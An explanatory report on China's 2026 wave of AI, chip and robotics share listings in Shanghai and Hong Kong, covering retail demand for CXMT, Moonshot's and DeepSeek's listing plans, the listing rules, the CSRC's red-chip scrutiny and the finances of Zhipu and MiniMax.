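# China's AI share listings of July 2026 and the rush of retail investors

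## What was reported in July 2026, and about which companies

In 2026 a run of Chinese companies in artificial intelligence, computer chips and robotics sold shares to the public for the first time, in initial public offerings (IPOs) in Shanghai and Hong Kong. By the end of August, the two cities had taken 21% of the money that new shares raised worldwide, according to *China's AI-fueled IPO boom hits $54 billion this year* (Chan, 2026). Retail investors, private people who trade with their own money, do much of the buying in Shanghai, and they applied for the new shares in very large numbers.

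Two news reports from late July covered the rush, one focusing on the companies selling shares and the other on the people buying them. The first was a column by Nicholas Gordon, Asia editor of the American business magazine Fortune, published on 23 July. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months. It also reported that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose low-cost models had unsettled the industry in early 2025, was aiming to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. Gordon attributed both plans to "media reports" rather than to the companies.

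A week later, the Singapore broadcaster CNA (Channel NewsAsia) published the second report, *China's AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings* (2026), which focused on investor demand. It reported that a wave of AI listings was attracting investors while Chinese AI firms sought fresh capital to fund growth "despite many still operating at a loss". CNA used the word "frenzy" in the headline but the milder "renewed investor interest" in its summary.

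The large offerings that reached the market in July 2026 came from a maker of memory chips and a maker of optical parts. The chatbot makers Moonshot and DeepSeek had not listed, so nobody could buy their shares on an exchange. Read one after the other, the two reports could easily give the impression that small investors were rushing to buy into the makers of China's chatbots.

### The companies

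An AI lab here means a company whose main work is building general AI models. In May, Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) counted five leading AI lab startups in China: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. Only Zhipu (the Beijing lab also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax had listed, both in Hong Kong in January. The other companies in the July news make hardware that AI runs on or robots that use it.

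| Company | Main product | Position at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | AI models | Listed in Hong Kong, seeking a second listing in Shanghai |
| MiniMax | AI models, including video generation | Listed in Hong Kong, preparing a second listing on the mainland |
| Moonshot AI | AI models (Kimi) | Private, reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong |
| DeepSeek | AI models | Private, reportedly planning to list in Shanghai |
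| CXMT | DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones | Newly listed in Shanghai |
| Zhongji Innolight | Optical transceivers, which link machines in data centers | Listed in Shenzhen, newly listed in Hong Kong |
| Biren | Processors for training and running AI | Listed in Hong Kong |
| Moore Threads | Processors similar to Nvidia's | Listed in Shanghai |
| Unitree | Humanoid robots | Private, about to list in Shanghai |

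CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) was the company that small investors were chasing in July. The South China Morning Post wrote of a "frenzy" two weeks before CNA did, in Liu's *CXMT’s mega IPO draws frenzy from retail investors to DeepSeek founder’s fund* (2026), which indicated that the hedge fund behind DeepSeek was also interested in the shares. A day later, Liu's *Chinese memory giant CXMT oversubscribed 212 times in mega Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported that nearly 10 million investor accounts had applied. The newspaper described CXMT as a rare way to bet on Beijing's drive for self-reliance in semiconductors. CXMT makes memory chips, not chatbots, and a Shanghai Stock Exchange newsletter (2026) lists it under semiconductors.

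CXMT is still an AI listing in a loose sense. Caixin put its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at 50.8 billion yuan, up 719% from a year earlier because of demand from AI. But CXMT does not fit the part of CNA's summary about losses, since it made a net profit of 33 billion yuan that quarter. The labs are the companies losing money. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. The shares investors rushed to buy in July were therefore largely not those of the loss-making companies, and the demand for CXMT shares is not evidence that small investors are pouring money into unprofitable labs.

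Anyone with access to Hong Kong shares could buy Zhipu or MiniMax from January. According to Fortune, by April Zhipu had risen more than 570% from its IPO price and MiniMax more than 470%. Both stocks sometimes moved 10% or more in a single day.

### What an IPO does for a company and its early backers

In an IPO, a company issues new shares, sells them at a fixed price and keeps the cash. It gains nothing directly from later price changes. Moore Threads, for example, sold its shares at 114.28 yuan each. Mainland investors took part through a lottery in which a winning ticket bought 500 shares, so the company received 57,140 yuan per winning ticket, before fees. City News Service's *Moore Threads Surges in IPO Debut on STAR Market* (2025) reports that the stock opened at 650 yuan on the first morning, which made those 500 shares worth 325,000 yuan. The ticket holder gained the difference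 of nearly 268,000 yuan. A large first-day rise is good publicity for a company, but it also suggests that the company could have charged more for its shares.

The indirect benefits can be larger. A listed company can raise more money from the market later, as Zhipu and MiniMax both set out to do within months. It can also pay staff in shares that have a market price. Gordon mentions reports that rivals were luring away DeepSeek's researchers with stock options, which would give even a lab with a rich founder a reason to list.

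An IPO gives people who funded a company while it was private a chance to sell their shares. Li He, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, described "long-awaited exit opportunities" for venture and private equity funds in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026), a Reuters story from the end of June. After CXMT's debut, the city government of Hefei, which together with its affiliates is the company's largest shareholder group, had an estimated paper profit of 1.16 trillion yuan, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 28)* (2026).

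Early holders' gains are usually only on paper at first, because a lock-up bars them from selling for a set period after the IPO. The shares that people can trade in the meantime are the free float. When the free float is small, a modest amount of buying can move the price a long way. A headline valuation such as CXMT's 3.3 trillion yuan is that price multiplied by all the company's shares, including those still locked up. Nobody has offered to pay that much for the whole company. When a lock-up ends, the free float grows, and holders who paid far less for their shares can sell, which may push the price down.

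### Who can buy in Shanghai, and who in Hong Kong

A-shares are shares of mainland companies that trade in yuan in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing. Most of those covered here are listed on the STAR Market, the technology board that the Shanghai exchange opened in 2019. Gordon says that companies choosing between Shanghai and Hong Kong are choosing their buyers. The mainland exchanges give them access to Chinese savings, above all from local retail investors, but little access to international funds. Hong Kong offers international funds, but money from the mainland is harder to reach there.

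Stock Connect, which links the mainland and Hong Kong markets, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Mainland investors can use it to buy eligible Hong Kong shares, and investors in Hong Kong and abroad can use it to buy eligible A-shares. *China's AI stocks deliver explosive gains, but foreign investors are left out*, a December 2025 article reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC, reports that most overseas individuals can take part in Shanghai debuts only through offshore funds that buy A-shares. It also quotes an estimate that shares typically become available through Stock Connect several months after listing. The article is a poor source, since it ranks Moore Threads' 400% first-day gain above another chipmaker's 700%, but it agrees with Gordon's account of the divide. As a result, the first-day gains in Shanghai go overwhelmingly to people and institutions inside China.

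A mainland company needs clearance from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) before it can list in Hong Kong, because Chinese regulators treat that as an overseas listing. Gordon thinks this may be "dicey" for companies in strategic technologies. According to Gordon, "national champions" such as Moore Threads, CXMT and Unitree tend to list on the mainland first, while large internet companies still prefer Hong Kong. The national champions either dominate their field or are replacing foreign technology that US export controls keep out of China.

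Biren is an exception that Gordon does not mention. It designs AI processors, a type of product that export controls restrict, and it listed in Hong Kong in January. Fortune (2026) reported that its shares rose almost 76% on the first day and that retail investors applied for more than 2,300 times the shares set aside for them. Kunlunxin, the chip unit of the search company Baidu, may become another exception. In June it was waiting for approval of a $2 billion listing in Hong Kong and, according to an unnamed source in the Reuters story, planned a smaller one in mainland China.

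Timing and status each explain part of this. Technology companies raised $15.7 billion from mainland listings in 2023 but only $2.7 billion in 2024, and during that lull some went to Hong Kong because it was open. By June 2026 the mainland was open again, and the CSRC had promised to support suitable Hong Kong-listed companies that wanted to list there. Zhipu and MiniMax are doing so, in the reverse of Gordon's order. The pattern is probably a tendency among hardware makers, and DeepSeek is the one lab that may follow it.

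### From December 2025 to December 2026

- 5 December 2025: Moore Threads begins trading in Shanghai and gains more than 400% in a day.
- 16 and 17 December: Zhipu and then MiniMax pass their hearings at the Hong Kong exchange, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings*.
- 31 December: Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, writes in an internal letter that the company has more than 10 billion yuan in cash. It is in no rush to list, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026).
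- 2 January 2026: Biren begins trading in Hong Kong.
- 8 and 9 January: Zhipu and MiniMax follow, a day apart, as Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) reports.
- 29 May: MiniMax signs a "listing guidance" agreement, which formally starts its preparations for a mainland IPO, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).
- June: Zhipu announces that it wants to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market. DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time, $7.4 billion of it.
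- 15 July: DeepSeek may apply for a mainland listing before the year is out, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026).
- 20 July: News spreads that Moonshot has asked its shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing.
- 27 July: CXMT begins trading in Shanghai and closes its first day up 466%.
- 30 July: Innolight begins trading in Hong Kong and falls 5%, according to *China's AI IPOs Fail To Lift A Slumping Stock Market* (2026). Mainland shares are about to end their worst month since January 2016.
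- August: Unitree lists.
- September: DeepSeek hires the broker CITIC Securities for its IPO, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Moonshot reportedly files in confidence in Hong Kong and, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, considers Shanghai as well.
- October: DeepSeek closes a private round of $15 billion, nearly double its first target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). Moonshot reportedly closes one that values it at about $50 billion.
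- 13 November: The Wall Street Journal reports that Moonshot is reorganizing its corporate structure for an IPO.
- Early December: Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has listed. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile by a research firm, gives the first quarter of 2027 as Moonshot's plan.

### What the evidence can show

Nearly all public information about the Moonshot and DeepSeek plans comes from anonymous sources. Such sources are often well informed, since shareholders and bankers see the documents before the public does, but they may also have shares to sell. Plans also change, and Moonshot went from "no rush" to a six-month timetable in under seven months. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) and Gordon's column appear to rely on the same Bloomberg reporting, so their agreement adds little confirmation. Moonshot declined to comment when news of the confidential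 filing came out, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*.

Subscription records are much more reliable, because the companies publish them, but they count the shares people applied for, and few applicants got any. They also need comparison with other IPOs. CXMT's online applicants sought 243.93 times the shares on offer, but DealStreetAsia's *CXMT'S $8.6b Shanghai IPO reflects investor caution amid tech selloff* treats that figure as a sign of restraint, since most recent Chinese IPOs had drawn far more demand. Share prices record what people actually paid, though only for the free float, and a first-day gain depends as much on how low the company set its offer price as on how keen the buyers were.

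Records and prices don't show investors' motives, but interviews can. In Sixth Tone's *For China’s Gen Z Investors, Patriotism Meets Portfolio Math*, for example, a 28-year-old who won 1,000 CXMT shares sold them as soon as trading opened. However, a few people chosen by a reporter cannot represent the holders of ten million accounts. Data on new accounts cover everyone, but they don't show whether an account opened in 2025 holds chip shares or shares in a power company. Academic studies of earlier IPOs have large samples and long follow-up, but they cover other companies in other years.

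Company filings are the most reliable source on money already earned and spent, because auditors check the accounts and directors are legally responsible for them. They are less reliable about the future, and companies themselves calculate the labs' favorite measure, annual recurring revenue (current income scaled up to a year). Official rules determine which companies may apply to list. Eligibility is the first question for labs with losses like Zhipu's, and by the end of June the Shanghai exchange had published rules to make it easier for developers of large language models to list on the STAR Market.

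## Official rules: how a loss-making AI company can list

Neither Shanghai nor Hong Kong requires a company to make a profit before it lists. Each exchange has several alternative entry tests, and a company needs to pass only one. The best-known AI labs can easily meet the financial thresholds. Official approval is harder to get, because it depends on officials' judgment and, for Hong Kong, on where the parent company is incorporated.

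### Shanghai's five listing standards

Each of the STAR Market's five standards sets a minimum for the company's expected market value at the IPO price, along with other conditions. The thresholds below date from the board's opening in 2019.

| Standard | Minimum market value | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Two years of profit totaling 50 million yuan, or one year of profit with revenue of 100 million |
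| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of 200 million yuan; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan; operating cash flow of 100 million over three years |
| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of 300 million yuan |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | No minimum revenue; a large potential market, interim results and any state approvals the product needs |

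Only the first standard requires a profit, and only the fifth has no financial condition beyond market value. Drug developers used the fifth most, since they can spend a decade testing a medicine before they sell any. About 20 companies had listed under it by mid-2025, but none since June 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Star Market to Launch 'Growth Tier' to Back Tech Startups*. The standard stayed in the rulebook for those two years, but regulators held back listings by unprofitable companies, so meeting the written conditions did not guarantee a listing.

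The CSRC reopened the route in June 2025. It announced a "growth tier", a section of the STAR Market for companies that have yet to make a profit, and promised to extend the fifth standard to AI, commercial spaceflight and low-altitude aviation, such as drones. Caixin's *A New Gold Rush Begins in China's Hard Tech Sector* (2025) reported that the tier opened in July with 32 companies. The first three newly registered companies joined on 28 October, according to the law firm Fangda Partners. The tier groups unprofitable companies so that investors can recognize them, but a newcomer still has to pass one of the five standards.

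The extension then came one industry at a time. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) published guidelines for rocket companies in December 2025. On 17 June 2026, the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, announced the extension to AI developers at a forum in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China's top securities regulator to expand support for IPOs in AI field* (2026). The exchange issued the details within a day.

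### What an AI developer has to show

The new rules cover companies that develop large AI models, run them for customers or build applications on them. Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* gives the same minimum expected market value of 4 billion yuan. The central condition is that the applicant already has at least one model on the market and in "large-scale application", according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's English summary, *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026).

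The full Chinese text of the Shanghai Stock Exchange's Guideline No. 10 (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*) sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale". The applicant has to show that it qualifies, using evidence such as its number of users, recent use of its models and its download rankings in the main AI communities. It must also argue that its technology leads the industry, partly by citing its models' rankings in well-known evaluations over the past year. A lab that gives its models away could do well on several of these measures while earning very little.

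The applicant still needs a definite plan for commercializing its models, and the exchange can reject the application if the prospects look clearly inadequate. The company also needs any state approvals the law requires for offering a model to the public. If it does business abroad, it must comply with the rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders. It must also warn investors in the prospectus that research may fail or sales may disappoint.

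The Shanghai Stock Exchange explained its reasoning in a drafting note, *《上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号》起草说明*. It said model developers spend heavily on research and computing for years before they reach commercial scale, which makes them broadly similar to the companies the fifth standard was meant for. The exchange will also give weight to whether experienced professional investors have already bought shares, which favors labs with well-known backers.

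### From tutoring to registration

A mainland listing begins with "tutoring", which some reports call listing guidance. A securities firm prepares the company to go public by checking its accounts and internal controls and teaching its directors the rules, while the CSRC's local office supervises. The securities firm then sponsors the application and submits the prospectus to the exchange. The exchange's reviewers send written questions, the company publishes its answers, and a listing committee votes. If the committee approves, the application goes to the CSRC, which must agree to register the offering before the company can sell shares.

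How long this takes depends heavily on policy. Wuhan Heyuan Biotechnology, which makes a blood protein from genetically modified rice, applied in 2022 but was delayed by the freeze on unprofitable companies. It did not pass the listing committee until July 2025, according to Caixin. Moore Threads applied at a better time. The exchange accepted its application in late June 2025, and its shares began trading a little over five months later. Zhipu had started tutoring that April with the state-backed investment bank CICC, but it listed in Hong Kong first.

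### Hong Kong's ordinary route and Chapter 18C

Hong Kong's ordinary rules also have a test that ignores profit. A company passes it with a market value of HK$4 billion and revenue of HK$500 million in its latest financial year. For technology companies with less revenue, the exchange added Chapter 18C to its listing rules in 2023. The chapter covers "specialist technology" fields, including AI, chips and robotics, and divides applicants by revenue:

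- A "commercial" company has revenue of at least HK$250 million in its latest financial year. It needs a market value of HK$6 billion, which the exchange has temporarily cut to HK$4 billion.
- A "pre-commercial" company has less revenue than that, or none. It needs HK$10 billion, temporarily cut to HK$8 billion.

The lower figures apply from September 2024 to the end of August 2027. Applicants under 18C must also spend a minimum share of their budget on research and have substantial investment from experienced outside investors.

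Until July 2026, a company that could pass an ordinary listing test had to use the ordinary route. On 24 July, the exchange's operator, HKEX, let such companies choose 18C instead, according to its *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). Companies that choose 18C this way no longer need the outside investors or the special warning at the front of the prospectus. The full paper, HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026), reports that several respondents doubted the change was worth the complexity, because the other reforms already provided most of the benefits. They are probably right about labs with substantial revenue.

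The same reforms made it easier for founders to keep control. Hong Kong lets some companies give founders shares with extra votes, and it halved the minimum market value for doing so from HK$40 billion to HK$20 billion. Smaller companies can also qualify if they are worth at least HK$6 billion and have revenue of at least HK$600 million. A company worth at least HK$40 billion can now give founders 20 votes per share instead of 10.

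### Filing in private

Companies applying to list in Hong Kong used to publish a draft prospectus on the day they applied. In May 2025 the exchange let specialist technology and biotech companies keep that draft private. HKEX counted five specialist technology listings in its annual report for 2025. Since 24 July 2026 every new applicant has had the same option, which the exchange now calls "non-public filing".

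The first document the public sees may now be a near-final prospectus, published after the company's hearing at the exchange. The company must publish it by the time banks start collecting orders from large investors. About 88% of respondents supported the change. Opponents said it would leave investors and analysts less time to study a company, while HKEX replied that the later document is more reliable than an early draft. Both points are fair, but small investors lose time, and few of them have analysts who can read several hundred pages quickly for them.

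Private filing also makes reports about listing plans harder to check. A lab can be months into an application with nothing on the exchange's website, so Moonshot may have applied even though no draft from it is public.

### Clearance from the CSRC

A company needs CSRC clearance to list in Hong Kong and must file for it within three working days of applying to the exchange. The CSRC included this deadline in its explanatory note on the draft rules, *关于《境内企业境外发行证券和上市备案管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明* (2021), and kept it in the final rules of 2023.

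A group cannot avoid the filing requirement just by having a foreign parent company. According to the note, the CSRC puts substance over form, looking at how much of the group's assets, revenue and profit is in China, who its senior managers are and where it operates. If the group counts as Chinese, its main operating company in China has to file.

### The pressure on red-chip companies

In a red-chip structure, a holding company registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, owns or controls a business in mainland China. Where Chinese law restricts foreign ownership, the holding company may control the business through contracts instead of shares, an arrangement called a variable interest entity, or VIE. Startups like red-chip structures because foreign funds can invest in dollars and sell their stakes more easily. Before March 2023, red-chip companies could list abroad without the CSRC's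 approval.

MiniMax listed in January 2026 with a Cayman parent, just before regulators grew less receptive to this "red-chip" structure. Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) reported on 17 March that regulators were discouraging red-chip applications but had not banned them. The CSRC then confirmed that it had told some companies to unwind their structures, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). Red chips were already a minority of applicants. GMT8 Press (2026) counted about 27 among the 186 companies that had applied in Hong Kong since the start of the year.

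In November the CSRC went further and told law firms that red-chip companies established after the 2023 rules came in must move their legal home to China before they can list abroad, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters story. The guidance itself is confidential. One source explained that many companies had kept applying without changing their structures, and that most had failed to convince the CSRC that they needed them.

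Approvals fell steeply. Reuters reported that the CSRC had cleared six red-chip listings in Hong Kong by late November, compared with 50 in all of 2025. The same article cites figures from the law firm Han Kun that imply only about 26 approvals in 2025 for companies with any kind of offshore holding. The two 2025 figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, so the size of the drop is unclear, but six is far below either.

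The CSRC has given little public explanation. It told Reuters in March that it was examining the "necessity and compliance" of these structures. Three unnamed people close to the matter said in the Khaleej Times story that the move came from China's state planning agency, which was worried about weak oversight of how red-chip companies use the money they raise. Lawyers and bankers in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* suggested wider motives, including keeping capital in China and discouraging American funds from investing in strategic industries. The concern about oversight is the best supported, since the wider motives are the advisers' interpretation.

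Unwinding an offshore structure is slow because foreign investors in the offshore parent have to swap their shares for shares in the Chinese company or be bought out, and each may have negotiated different rights. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) puts the time at six to twelve months, plus regulatory reviews. StepFun began early, converting its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April. Three sources in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* said it was preparing for a Hong Kong listing, and AsiaOne still described the move as unfinished in November. Moonshot went through a similar overhaul before it reportedly filed, according to Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

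On 1 April the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised AI companies not to rush to dismantle their structures. Waiting turned out to be risky, because a young company that followed this advice until November would have lost more than seven months.

### A lab with revenue of 2 billion yuan and a loss of 4 billion

A hypothetical AI lab had revenue of 2 billion yuan (about HK$2.3 billion) last year and lost 4 billion yuan. It is incorporated in mainland China and has three years of accounts and a widely used chatbot.

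| Route | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| STAR first standard | Fails | It has no profit |
| STAR second standard | Very likely passes | Revenue is ten times the minimum, and labs spend heavily on research |
| STAR third standard | Almost certainly fails | It is very unlikely to have positive cash flow |
| STAR fourth standard | Passes | Revenue is more than six times the minimum |
| STAR fifth standard | Could pass | It would have to satisfy reviewers on technology and prospects |
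| Hong Kong, ordinary route | Passes | Revenue is more than four times the minimum |
| Hong Kong, Chapter 18C | Likely passes | It counts as a commercial company |

These results assume the lab meets the minimum market values, which should be easy. The highest minimum it faces in Shanghai is 4 billion yuan, or twice its annual revenue. Moonshot's reported valuation of $50 billion in October was more than 80 times 4 billion yuan.

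So the lab doesn't need the 2026 extension for AI developers. The extension matters for a smaller lab with revenue of, say, 100 million yuan, which would fail the second and fourth standards and could use only the fifth. The exchange wrote the guideline for good developers that have not yet reached "a certain scale of revenue". In Hong Kong, the smaller lab would count as pre-commercial and need a market value of HK$8 billion.

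Where the lab's parent company is incorporated would affect its ability to list far more than the size of its losses. If the parent were a Cayman company formed in late 2023, the CSRC's reported guidance would block a Hong Kong listing until the lab moved its legal home to mainland China, regardless of its finances. Shanghai does accept some red-chip companies (mainland businesses with offshore parents), but Conventus Law notes that they must meet much higher thresholds for market value and revenue. Most therefore have to unwind their offshore structure for a normal mainland listing too.

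### Measures against hype, manipulation and poor filings

The binding rules that the CSRC introduced in 2026 deal mainly with insiders and large shareholders. Short-swing trading rules took effect on 7 April, according to LexisNexis' *CSRC Issues Several Provisions on the Regulation of Short-swing Trading* (2026). Chinese law makes directors, senior managers and holders of 5% or more give up their profit if they buy and sell the company's shares within six months, and the new rules clarify whom this covers and how to count the six months. Another set, in force since 1 December, defines illegal share sales by major holders and sets the penalties, as Yicai Global's *China to Crack Down on Major Shareholders' Illegal Sell-Downs* reports. Early backers with very large paper profits have a reason to look for ways around a lock-up. Neither set of rules stops them from selling once the lock-up ends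 or limits what small investors may pay for a new share.

Under Hong Kong's new binding measure, when the exchange sends back an application that is not substantially complete, it publishes the reasons and the names of all the professional firms that worked on it. Previously it named only the sponsor, the bank leading the application. An older rule bars a company from releasing publicity about its IPO in Hong Kong until the exchange has reviewed the material. If a company breaks that rule, the exchange can suspend its review of the application and delay the listing until the effect of the publicity has worn off.

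When Wu opened the STAR Market to AI developers in June, he also promised that the CSRC would punish market manipulation, insider trading and hype around technology themes, according to Particle.news' *China Opens Onshore and Hong Kong Routes for AI Startups* (2026). In July, the Shanghai Stock Exchange said authorities had investigated 247 financial fraud cases since 2024 and removed 21 companies from the market for serious fraud. Those figures cover companies of every kind, so they don't show whether the CSRC acted on its promise about technology hype. Wu was still encouraging new share sales on 3 August, when he renewed the CSRC's promise to support Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026).

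An unannounced slowdown in Hong Kong IPO approvals probably affected AI companies more than any other step. According to AsiaOne, the CSRC has slowed these approvals since September, especially for AI, chip and humanoid robot companies, after the "market frenzy" in those sectors. The article mentions no published rule behind the slowdown. Nearly 600 applications, most of them from mainland companies, were waiting in Hong Kong at the end of October.

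## Company filings: revenue, losses and spending at Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax are the only leading Chinese AI lab startups that publish accounts. Both companies' 2025 figures are audited. Their figures for the first half of 2026 are unaudited, though Ernst & Young reviewed MiniMax's, which is a lighter check than an audit. Revenue at both labs grew about fourfold or more in a year, and both still spend far more than they earn.

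### Revenue and gross margin

Zhipu's revenue was 57 million yuan in 2022 and 125 million in 2023, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). The later figures below come from Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, which the company issued under its new English name, Z.AI. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. Adjusted net loss excludes listing expenses and certain non-cash items.

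| Zhipu, million yuan | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Net loss | Adjusted net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 312 | 56.3% | 2,195 | 2,958 | 2,466 |
| 2025 | 724 | 41.0% | 3,180 | 4,718 | 3,182 |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 50.0% | 1,595 | 2,358 | 1,752 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 26.4% | 2,131 | 2,072 | 1,964 |

Zhipu's main source of revenue changed within a year. In 2025 it earned 74% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of revenue, or 825 million yuan, came from its open platform and API (application programming interface), through which customers send requests to models in Zhipu's data centers and pay for what they use. General-purpose models for large companies brought in 67 million yuan, and AI agents for companies brought in 56 million.

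Zhipu's API business, which charges by usage, is growing faster than its installation business but has a lower margin. The API margin was 24.6% in the first half, up from slightly below zero a year earlier, while the shrinking installation business had a margin of about 38%. Because more sales came from the API business, Zhipu's overall margin fell by almost half even as the API margin rose.

Zhipu also reports that its average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and late August, while the cost of producing each token (a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word) fell by 80%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported margin, which is the safer guide. The API margin was already about 22% in the second half of 2025, and doubling the price while cutting the cost by 80% should have lifted it above 90%. Either most of the change came too late to affect the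 first half, or the cost saving applies to only part of the business.

MiniMax reports in US dollars and had no revenue in 2022. The table draws on its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

| MiniMax, million dollars | Revenue | Gross margin | Net loss | Adjusted net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | −24.7% | 269 | 89 |
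| 2024 | 30.5 | 12.2% | 465 | 244 |
| 2025 | 79.0 | 25.4% | 1,872 | 251 |
| First half of 2025 | 30.4 | 12.1% | 402 | 139 |
| First half of 2026 | 116.6 | 17.9% | 358 | 293 |

MiniMax started out making consumer apps, such as the chat companion Talkie and the video generator Hailuo AI. Apps brought in 70% of revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later they brought in $43 million, or 37%, and the rest came from its open platform and other services for businesses and developers. About 61% of revenue came from outside mainland China.

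MiniMax's latest gross margin was 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier, and the company attributes the rise to more efficient infrastructure. But the margin averaged 25.4% over the whole of 2025, so it must have been about 34% in the second half of that year. It then roughly halved, probably because the platform business was growing faster than the apps.

### Research and computing

Zhipu spent 2.2 yuan on research and development for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 4.4 in 2025. MiniMax spent $297 million, about 2.5 times its revenue and more than double what it spent a year earlier. It attributes the increase mainly to cloud computing for training models.

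Computing is very likely the largest cost at both companies. Zhipu's staff costs, including shares given to employees, were 1.36 billion yuan in 2025, less than a third of its operating costs. MiniMax has 568 full-time employees, and their pay made up about 15% of its costs in the first half of 2026. Zhipu's capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, but only because it mostly stopped leasing machines and bought computing as a service instead.

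### Why preferred shares inflate a loss

MiniMax's net loss in 2025 was nearly 24 times its revenue. Most of that loss, almost $1.6 billion, came from revaluing financial liabilities and involved no cash, according to 第一财经's *港股“AI双雄”剧烈震荡，解禁期大考在即* (2026).

Investors in a private startup usually receive preferred shares, which they can convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, make the company buy back. International accounting rules can require the company to record these shares as debt because of the buy-back right. MiniMax had to revalue that debt as the company's value changed.

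Suppose investors pay $100 million for preferred shares, and a later funding round implies that the shares are worth $300 million. The higher valuation raises the company's debt to those investors by $200 million, so it records a $200 million loss without paying out any money.

MiniMax's preferred shares were a $3.6 billion liability at the end of 2025. When the company listed in January 2026, they converted into ordinary shares, which count as equity. Largely as a result, MiniMax went from net liabilities of $2.6 billion in December to net assets of $1.3 billion in June.

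The effect was much smaller at Zhipu. In 2025 it recorded a charge of 937 million yuan, about a fifth of its net loss, on shares that investors could make it buy back. Even without that charge, Zhipu's loss was more than five times its revenue.

These charges also explain why both companies could report smaller net losses in August. Compared with the first half of 2025, the net loss fell by 12% at Zhipu and 11% at MiniMax, while the adjusted net loss rose by 12% at Zhipu and more than doubled at MiniMax. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the underlying business, but it leaves out shares given to staff. Zhipu gave staff shares worth 558 million yuan in 2025, which used no cash but diluted other shareholders.

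### Cash and the money from the IPOs

MiniMax held $1.32 billion in cash and financial investments at the end of June, up from $1.05 billion in December. Its interim results include no cash-flow statement, but its cash use can be estimated from the balance sheet at roughly $520 million over the six months, or $87 million a month. The change in its equity implies that the IPO brought in about $690 million, and it borrowed another $98 million from banks, but its funds grew by only about $270 million.

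MiniMax's adjusted loss in early 2026 was only $49 million a month, less than the cash it was using. Much of the difference went into prepayments and other receivables, which grew by about $250 million, and equipment, which grew by $73 million. MiniMax doesn't explain the prepayments, but the most likely reason is to reserve computing capacity. The 2025 net loss, by contrast, greatly overstated the company's cash use.

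In July MiniMax raised about $2 billion more by selling 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds. This was nearly three times what it had raised in its IPO. Together with the cash it held in June, the money would last a little over three years if it used $87 million a month. The bonds fall due in 2027, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each. If the share price is below that when the bonds mature, MiniMax will probably have to repay them in cash, and its money would then last only about two and a half years.

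Zhipu ended 2025 with 2.3 billion yuan in cash. A rough estimate suggests that it used about 2.6 billion yuan that year, or a little over 210 million a month. Its adjusted loss was higher, at 265 million a month, and it used less cash than that partly because the amount it owed to suppliers and other creditors grew. In the first half of 2026, the adjusted loss rose to 327 million a month.

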